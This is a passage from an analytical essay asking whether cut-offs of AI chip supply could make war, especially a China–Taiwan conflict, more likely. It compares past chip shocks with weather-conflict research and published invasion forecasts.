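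So destruction would help China only if it slowed the United States more than the war slowed China. Nobody knows whether it would, and Chinese leaders could misjudge it in either direction.

### Analysts who think chips are secondary

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agricultural. It doubts that China would use force to gain TSMC. Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors Are Secondary* (2022) says an invasion for chips is possible but probably not the main scenario to prepare for. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* expects China to "simply shrug" at the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, and suggests China might destroy them itself to demoralise the island's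 population.

Taipei Times (2025) makes a similar point about the United States. Washington has tried to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, but the island has been a chip power for two decades at most, so the policy can't be due to chips.

These writers are persuasive about why China wants Taiwan but less so about timing, because a motive that has stayed the same since 1949 can't explain why the risk would be higher in one year than another. Thompson, like Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, mostly argues that chips could affect when China acts. Buhaug and Burke's team similarly addressed different questions in their dispute over African civil wars.

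The Council on Foreign Relations also concedes part of their case. In another article, it says that Taiwan's chips help deter war by making it more damaging to China, although it thinks this deterrent is too weak to protect the island. If the chips do help deter war, cutting China off from them would weaken that deterrent, at least slightly.

The table shows which version each writer holds.

| Writer | Version of the claim | Qualification |
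|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None | A bid for AI dominance is the cause; the loss of chips is a result |
| AI Futures Project | Raises the risk somewhat | Hawks urge an attack, but leaders have other options |
| Thompson, 2025 | Raises the risk somewhat | Depends on which inputs the US restricts |
| Thompson, 2026 | Close to "makes war likely" | Only if the US alone has decisive military AI |
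| Powers-Riggs and Bresnick | Raises the risk somewhat | Politics remains the main factor |
| Pham and Scholten | Raises the risk somewhat | Through broad controls that make China self-sufficient |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Little or no effect | Chips raise the cost of war but don't drive the decision |
| Global Taiwan Institute | Little effect | An invasion for chips is possible but secondary |
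| The National Interest | No effect | Chips matter as a target, not as a cause |

In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, from February 2026, Dan Hutcheson predicts a conflict over Taiwan in 2027, mainly because China's economy is slowing and Xi has told the army to be ready by that year. He mentions unequal access to TSMC and American rearmament as added pressures. Even if his prediction came true, it would not show that chips caused the conflict.

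### Deliberate shocks

These are all arguments about what a state might do. In a few past cases, governments did cut off a rival's chips or the materials for making them.

| Shock | Cause | Size | Duration | States affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, from October 2022 | The US restricted sales of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and technical help | China lost legal access to the best AI chips | Four years so far, partly loosened since 2025 | China, plus Dutch and Japanese exporters | Smuggling, more Chinese investment in chips, trade retaliation |
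| Chinese mineral controls, from August 2023 | China required export licences for gallium and germanium, and later for several rare earths | China is the dominant supplier of these materials | On and off; China suspended the harshest measures in November 2025 | The US and its allies | Trade talks and a temporary truce |
| Nexperia dispute, autumn 2025 | The Dutch government took control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from its Chinese plant | A large share of the simple chips used in cars | About a month at its worst | The Netherlands, China and countries with large car industries | Some car factories cut output; both governments eased their measures in November |

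Only the first, the 2022 controls, resembles a compute shock. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes them as covering machinery and human assistance as well as chips, so China couldn't just build what it could no longer buy. The controls had an effect. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote the head of Huawei's cloud business admitting in 2024 that China faced "limited computing power", and they report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, delayed a model because it lacked chips.

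But China also found ways to adapt. DeepSeek had earlier matched leading American models with far fewer chips, and Huawei designed AI chips that a Chinese factory could make. The United States then eased some of its restrictions. According to Pham and Scholten, it lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025 and began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case in January 2026. It had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies by June.

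China has so far responded to the controls mainly through trade. It restricted mineral exports, spent heavily on its own chip industry and negotiated. Homer-Dixon listed these kinds of responses as alternatives to force for societies facing scarcity.

### Why deliberate shocks can't be read like weather

A government can't choose when a drought happens, but it does choose when to cut off a rival's chips, and it tends to do so when the two are already on bad terms:

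> worsening relations → export controls
>
> worsening relations → military pressure

Export controls and military crises can then rise together even if neither affects the other. In an invented rivalry with ten tense years and ten calm ones, a military crisis happens in half of the tense years and a tenth of the calm ones, with or without export controls.

| | Tense years | Calm years | Expected crises | Share of years with a crisis |
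|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in force | 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 42% |
| No controls | 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 18% |

Crises seem more than twice as common under controls, even though the controls have no effect. Fixed effects for each pair of states wouldn't correct this, because tension within a pair changes over time.

The order of events in 2022 makes it hard to tell whether the US chip controls affected Chinese military activity. China held very large exercises around Taiwan that August, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The controls came two months later. Chinese military activity rose over the year as a whole, but much of the increase came before the controls.

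The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a government that thinks a cut-off would start a war will probably not impose it, so the shocks that do happen may be the safer ones. Governments also tend to lift controls when relations improve, as China did with its mineral controls after Xi met President Trump in October 2025, so the end of a deliberate shock is no more random than its beginning. There are too few cases to tell which of these biases is larger.

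### Accidental shocks

Fires, storms and earthquakes avoid most of this problem.

| Shock | Cause | Size | Duration | States affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shortage, 2020–2022 | The pandemic disrupted production and changed demand | Shortages in many industries | About two years | Nearly all | Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles; governments subsidised chip factories |
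| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Power cuts stopped chip plants in Austin | Several large plants | Weeks | The US, and customers abroad | The car industry's shortage worsened |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | A fire damaged a Japanese factory | One production line, mostly for car chips | About one month to restart and three to recover fully | Japan, and carmakers abroad | Renesas moved some production elsewhere |
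| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | A magnitude 7.2 earthquake | Brief stoppages at many plants | Hours to days for most machines | Taiwan, and potentially all its customers | Little lasting disruption |
| Memory-chip shortage, from late 2025 | Data centres bought more memory, and makers shifted production towards AI | Steep price rises for phone and computer makers | Still under way in early 2026 | Nearly all | Higher prices and plans for new factories |

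None of these led to a war between states. But they were mostly small, short or shared, so they are weak tests of whether a compute shock would cause war. The earthquake hit the most important place in the industry, but the disruption ended too quickly to leave anyone without computing power for long. The fire and the freeze mainly affected carmakers.

The two long shortages hit almost every country at once. A worldwide shortage doesn't leave one rival behind another, which is the situation Thompson and the others fear. As with El Niño, including a constant for each year in the model would also remove the effect of a worldwide shortage. The first shortage also wasn't entirely accidental, because Chinese companies had added to demand by stockpiling chips as the United States moved to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

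Supplies of memory and AI chips have failed to keep up with demand, but they have not collapsed. Thompson reported that in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive called the company's own output the bottleneck for AI data centres. TSMC had kept its investment roughly flat from 2022 to 2024. It plans to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but a new factory takes two or three years to build, so TSMC expects large increases in supply only from 2028. A state that gets fewer new chips than it wanted still has the ones it already owns.

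Losing Taiwan's chip supply would be a much larger shock than any in the table. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and that industries using chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of output a year. A 2024 Baker Institute paper forecasts that such a disruption would be far worse than the pandemic shortage. But the most likely causes are an invasion or a blockade, in which case the conflict would have begun before the shock.

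### How much eight peaceful shocks can show

The two tables contain eight shocks and no interstate war. If each shock had a probability *p* of leading to war, and the eight were independent, the chance of seeing no war would be

$$(1-p)^8$$

At *p* = 31 per cent, the chance of no war is only about 5 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence that shocks of this kind are not enough to cause war, and fairly strong evidence that they don't make it likely. But at *p* = 5 per cent, the chance of no war is 66 per cent, so the record is little help in distinguishing a 5 per cent risk from no risk.

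Even this treats the evidence as stronger than it is. The freeze and the fire both happened during the global shortage, so the eight cases are not independent, and a factory fire in Japan is weak evidence of what a great power would do if it lost most of its AI chips. Only the US controls come close to the kind of shock the claim describes, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

Researchers could learn more by counting acts of military pressure short of war. Taiwan's defence ministry, for example, publishes daily figures for Chinese military aircraft near the island. No statistical study seems to have tested whether these flights, or any other measure of military pressure, respond to changes in chip supply. The closest is the research behind Pham and Scholten's article. They say it finds that trade still deters militarized conflict, but that what states trade matters more than how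 much. That research covers dependence between states in general, not what happens when a state suddenly loses its supply of chips.

A study of flights would need to separate chip shocks from politics even when the shock was an accident. China held large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, seven weeks after the earthquake. They began three days after Taiwan inaugurated a president whom China regards as a separatist, and the inauguration explains them much better than a brief stoppage at TSMC does.

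## Which inferences carry over from weather to computing power?

There have been too few chip shocks to show how dangerous a large one would be. The weather record is much longer, so someone who wants a number for a compute shock might borrow one from it, such as the 14 per cent from 2013 or the 2.5 per cent from 2024. Whether that is legitimate depends on external validity, or how far a finding holds beyond the cases that produced it.

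Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, distinguish generalising from transporting. A researcher generalises by going from a sample to the population it came from, for example from some African countries to all of Africa. Transporting a finding means applying it to a population that the sample didn't come from, which is usually harder. They write the problem as a sum:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect in the target} + b_{S1} + b_{S2} + b_P + b_V$$

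- **b_S1** is the error that arises if the places that had the shock already differed from the others.
- **b_S2** is the error that arises if those places also respond to the shock differently from the others in the study.
- **b_P** is the error that arises if places outside the study respond differently from those inside it.
- **b_V** is the error that arises if the study measured a different cause or outcome from the one that matters.

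Random variation in weather removes much of the first two errors but doesn't reduce the last two, and neither would more weather data of the same kind. Findley and colleagues warn that large-N studies share this limitation, contrary to popular belief.

### What has to match

Findley and colleagues list six things that can differ between a study and its target: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. For one shock to serve as evidence about another, the two should have the same kind of cause, actor, channel and outcome, and the new shock should be within the range of sizes already studied. If any of these conditions isn't met, anyone making the comparison has to argue separately that the difference doesn't matter.

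It is harder to argue that a finding carries over when several of the five features differ at once, and all five differ between weather and computing power. Findley and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a survey experiment on aid and social trust in Liberia in 2000. Its result might hold in a later year, or with another measure of trust, but not when both change.

| | Weather studies | Compute shock | What the difference does to the risk of war |
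|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Chance | Often a rival's decision | Likelier, if a rival is responsible |
| Actor | A farmer deciding whether to join a rebellion | A government deciding whether to attack an armed rival | Less likely |
| Channel | Lost harvest income | Lost AI capability | Unknown |
| Outcome | Mostly civil conflict | Interstate war | Fewer extra wars for the same percentage; the percentage itself is unknown |
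| Size | Mostly within 2σ of normal | Up to a near-total cut-off | Probably likelier, by an unknown amount |

### Cause and actor

When a rival deliberately cuts off a government's chips, the government has a motive for war that is missing from the weather studies. It has someone to retaliate against, and force might restore the supply, whereas no attack can bring rain. The government can also negotiate with its rival, which is a peaceful way out that a drought doesn't offer, but the motive for war remains. An earthquake that stops the factories doesn't create this motive.

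Farmers and governments also respond to shocks differently. Suppose that each of 100,000 farm labourers would join a rebel group if wages fell low enough, but that how low varies from person to person. A drought that lowers wages slightly might lead a few hundred to join, and a worse drought a few hundred more, so the effect is gradual. A government makes a single decision. A severe shock may change nothing if the government is far from attacking, while a mild one may be enough if it is already close. The average effect of a compute shock therefore depends on how often governments are close to war when the shock comes, which a study of farmers can't measure.

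Most governments are rarely close to going to war. Attacking an armed rival puts a country's army and economy at risk, and some rivals have nuclear weapons. War is also less likely because a government has reserves, credit and diplomats, so it can wait longer than a labourer with no harvest.

### Lost income and lost capability

A poor harvest lowers people's current income, whereas a loss of new chips mainly lowers what a state expects to be able to do later, since the chips it already owns keep working. The main worry is therefore preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect this risk. They apply this framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed human abilities, and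 ask whether states might fight to gain its advantages or deny them to a rival.

A simple version of the logic shows why the direction is uncertain. A state that expects to weaken gains from attacking now only if

$$p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}} > c$$

Here *p* is its chance of winning a war, now or later, and *c* is the cost of war as a share of what is at stake. The formula assumes that a state that waits will get a settlement in proportion to its later strength, and that its rival can't credibly promise more. In this invented example, war costs 30 per cent of what is at stake:

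| | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Difference | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 50% | 30% | 20 points | No |
| Shock weakens the state only later | 50% | 10% | 40 points | Yes |
| Shock weakens the state now and later | 35% | 10% | 25 points | No |

The same loss of future strength leads to war in the second row but not in the third, because there the state is already too weak to gain from attacking. Similarly, the IGC says climate shocks can embolden one side while weakening the other, or push both to negotiate.

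### Outcome and size

Even if the percentage effect were the same, it would add fewer wars between states than civil conflicts, because wars between states are rarer. Civil conflict was under way in 27 per cent of the country-years in the 2004 African study, so a 14 per cent increase would add nearly four percentage points. If two hostile states have a 2 per cent risk of war in a given year, the same increase would add 0.28 points. There is also little reason to expect the same percentage, since the 2013 average included no interstate wars.

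The size of the shock is a separate problem. Suppose that a country's yearly chip purchases have a standard deviation of 15 per cent around their trend. Losing 90 per cent of them would then be a 6σ shock. At the 2013 median of 14 per cent per 1σ, the risk of conflict would rise by 84 per cent if the effects add, or 119 per cent if they compound. At the 2024 average of 2.5 per cent, it would rise by 15 or 16 per cent. But, as with the climate projections for 2050, nobody knows whether adding or compounding holds for so large a change.

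A near-total cut-off can also be milder than it sounds. If a country has 100 units of computing power and expects to buy another 100 this year, a 90 per cent cut in purchases leaves it with 110 units at the end of the year. That is 45 per cent less than it planned but 10 per cent more than it started with. A failed harvest leaves a village with less food than the year before, much as destroying a country's data centres would leave it with less computing power. Larger shocks probably raise the risk of war by more, but how much more may depend on whether leaders compare their position with last year's, with their plans or with their rival's.

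### The case that compute is more dangerous

Chip production is so concentrated that a country cut off from TSMC's best chips has no comparable supplier, while a country with a failed harvest can buy grain from many exporters. Substitution and trade, two of the peaceful responses to scarcity that Homer-Dixon listed, are therefore slower and weaker after a chip cut-off than after a failed harvest. If a rival government caused the cut-off, the public and the army also know whom to blame.

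The effects of a compute shock may also last longer than those of a rainfall shock. In the African rainfall data, about a sixth of one year's departure from normal carried over into the next, so a 30 per cent shortfall shrinks to 5 per cent after a year and to less than 1 per cent after two. Computing power doesn't return to normal like this. If two rivals double their computing power every year and one misses a year, it stays at half the other's level, and the absolute gap doubles every year. If AI also speeds up AI research, the ratio between them could grow too. Leaders who believed this might think they had little time to act.

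It is unclear when that fear would be strongest. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come in the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. In the ambiguous period, a government might overestimate how much a cut-off would harm it, but it might also doubt that AGI was close enough to justify a war.

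### The case that compute is less dangerous

A compute shock lacks much of what makes a bad harvest dangerous. It doesn't leave large numbers of people hungry, out of work and cheap for rebels to recruit. A government short of chips can ration those it has and give its armed forces first claim. It can also seek more through smuggling, domestic production or negotiation, as China has. A war over Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip factories and so make the attacker's own shortage worse.

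Governments can also prepare. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the formula above, resilience would limit the fall in a state's later strength, and assurance would improve the settlement it could expect if it waited.

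India's job guarantee seems to have weakened the link between poor rain and rebellion by protecting incomes, which makes it a loose parallel to the ideas for AI. Those ideas are still proposals, so they show how governments might lower the risk but not that it is already low.

### Why weather data can't settle it

Each case rests on features that hardly vary in the weather data. Take blame, and suppose the true relationship is

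$$\text{change in risk} = \beta \times \text{size} + \gamma \times \text{size} \times \text{blame}$$

where blame is 1 if a rival caused the shock and 0 if nobody did. In the weather studies blame is always 0, so the second term disappears. The data fit equally well whether γ is large, zero or negative, and another thousand years of rainfall records wouldn't change that. The same is true of a supply that comes from a single island, or a loss that leaves a state permanently behind its rival.

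Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, offer a way to be open about this kind of gap. Their method uses experiments from several places to calculate a range for the effect in a place that had no experiment. The range depends on what the researcher assumes about how local conditions change the effect. They assess the method by leaving out one country at a time and calculating its range from the others.

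None of the weather studies contains a compute shock, so there is no country to leave out. The answer therefore depends entirely on how large we assume the effect of a compute shock could be compared with that of weather. If the limit is ten times weather's 2.5 per cent relative effect, a 2 per cent risk of war rises to 2.5 per cent at most; if the limit is a hundred times, the risk could reach 7 per cent.

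It is doubtful that even the direction of the effect carries over from weather to computing power, though direction often carries over more easily than size. Heat and drought seem to raise the risk of civil conflict on average, yet Devlin and Hendrix found fewer disputes between two states in years when both were dry.

### From a percentage to a risk

Suppose two hostile states have a 2 per cent chance of going to war in an ordinary year, and imagine 10,000 years in which one of them suffers a compute shock.

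| Effect of the shock | Risk of war in the year | Wars in 10,000 shock years | Extra wars | Share of those wars due to the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.5% increase | 2.05% | 205 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 14% increase | 2.28% | 228 | 28 | 12% |
| 100% increase | 4% | 400 | 200 | 50% |

Even if a shock doubles a 2 per cent risk of war, peace is still 96 per cent likely. To make war more likely than not, the shock would have to raise the odds of war (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) from 2/98 to more than 1, which means multiplying them by more than 49. If each 1σ raised the odds by 14 per cent and the effect compounded, that would take a shock of about 30σ.

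The last column of the table is the attributable share:

$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{R - 1}{R}$$

*R* is the risk of war after a shock divided by the ordinary risk. At a 14 per cent increase, *R* is 1.14 and shocks cause about 12 per cent of the wars that follow them, or 28 out of 228. The other 200 would have happened anyway, so a historian who blamed shocks for all 228 would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

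The 12 per cent is a net figure. If the shocks had prevented 50 wars and caused 78 others, the total would still be 228, but the shocks would have caused 34 per cent of them. The 12 per cent also covers only wars that follow shocks. If a shock happened in one year out of twenty, the same 14 per cent increase would account for only about 0.7 per cent of all wars.

### Using a forecast for Taiwan

The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration. Anyone replacing it with a published forecast needs to know exactly what that forecast covers. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* explains that a complete forecast states an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe.

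TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reports that in mid-June 2026 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave a 15.5 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 31 December 2027, about eighteen and a half months later. From that starting point, a relative increase of 2.5 per cent gives 15.9 per cent, an increase of 14 per cent gives 17.7 per cent and a doubling gives 31 per cent. The odds would have to multiply by about 5.5, instead of 49, to make an invasion more likely than not. The attributable shares stay the same, because they depend only on *R*.

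Other forecasters gave lower figures. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus from only 18 forecasts was a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from December 2025. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years* (casens, 2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus, had drawn 886 forecasters by November 2025. The table converts each forecast to a yearly rate, assuming a constant risk.

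| Forecasters | Outcome | Period | Probability | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | December 2025 to May 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus users | Full-scale invasion | Mid-November 2025 to end of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Polymarket traders | Invasion | Mid-June 2026 to end of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |

RAND's forecasters gave the lowest yearly rate, although their question covered the widest range of attacks. The gap between 2 and 10 per cent is far larger than the effect of a 14 per cent increase on either figure. Metaculus users had put the risk at 15 per cent earlier that autumn, when 858 of them had answered casens's question. They gave a full-scale blockade before 2030 a 40 per cent chance, so the estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome is chosen.

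A market price isn't quite a probability, either. A trader who thinks the true chance of invasion is 10 per cent can bet against it for 84.5 cents and get back 90 cents on average, a return of about 4 per cent a year. The trader might do as well by leaving the money in a bank, so the price could stay at 15.5 per cent even if many traders thought it too high.

The yearly rates are rough because the risk probably varies from year to year. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported on 1 October that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. The reasons include military delays and China's hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. China might consider force after that if the pro-independence party wins again. All these forecasts already allow for the possibility of a chip shock, so if such a shock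 makes war more likely, the risk without one should be slightly lower than forecast.

### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could start by defining the outcome before they see any results. Forecasting sites already do this. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022) counted only an invasion and conquest that left Chinese forces in control of a Taiwanese island for more than 24 hours. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) used a lower threshold of two or more deaths across both sides' forces combined. Such rules stop anyone from deciding afterwards that a near miss counts. A study of compute shocks would also have to specify its model in advance, including how large a loss of chips counts as a shock, how soon a conflict must follow and which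 controls to use.

The study should also count shocks that were not followed by a military crisis. Researchers could list every quarter in which a country's imports of advanced chips fell by, say, 30 per cent, and only then check for crises. Crises that occurred without a shock would belong in the comparison group.

Counts can't show why a government attacked or held back, so historians need documents on how leaders reasoned. Records of Japan's 1941 leadership conferences, for example, show officials discussing how long their oil would last after the American embargo. These records are better evidence of a link between the cut-off and the war than the order of events alone. But people remember the Japanese case because war followed, so historians would also need similar records from cut-offs that ended peacefully. The Chinese and American records on chips will probably stay closed for decades.

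War games would give results sooner, but they need a comparison group. Every team would play the same crisis, but the organisers would tell a random half that they had lost most of their chip supply. If 20 per cent of teams normally choose force and the shock doubles that to 40 per cent, the organisers would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a 14 per cent increase, from 20 to about 23 per cent, they would need more than 3,000 in each. The players would also risk nothing, unlike real leaders.

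Finally, forecasters could estimate the risk of war with and without a shock. In Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification*, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 10 per cent if China renounced force and 41 per cent if it didn't. The 31-point gap may overstate the effect of renouncing force, because China would be more likely to renounce it if it had already decided against war. Metaculus' *What will be the value of the Taiwan Stock Index* (2025) forecasts share prices conditional on an invasion, so it concerns the effects of a war rather than its causes.

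It would be more useful to ask forecasters how likely an invasion is within a year if an earthquake halves Taiwan's chip exports, and how likely it is if no such earthquake happens. An earthquake is a better condition than an export ban because forecasters would also take a ban as a sign that relations had worsened. Their answers would still measure only what they believe, and only one of the two could be checked against what happens.
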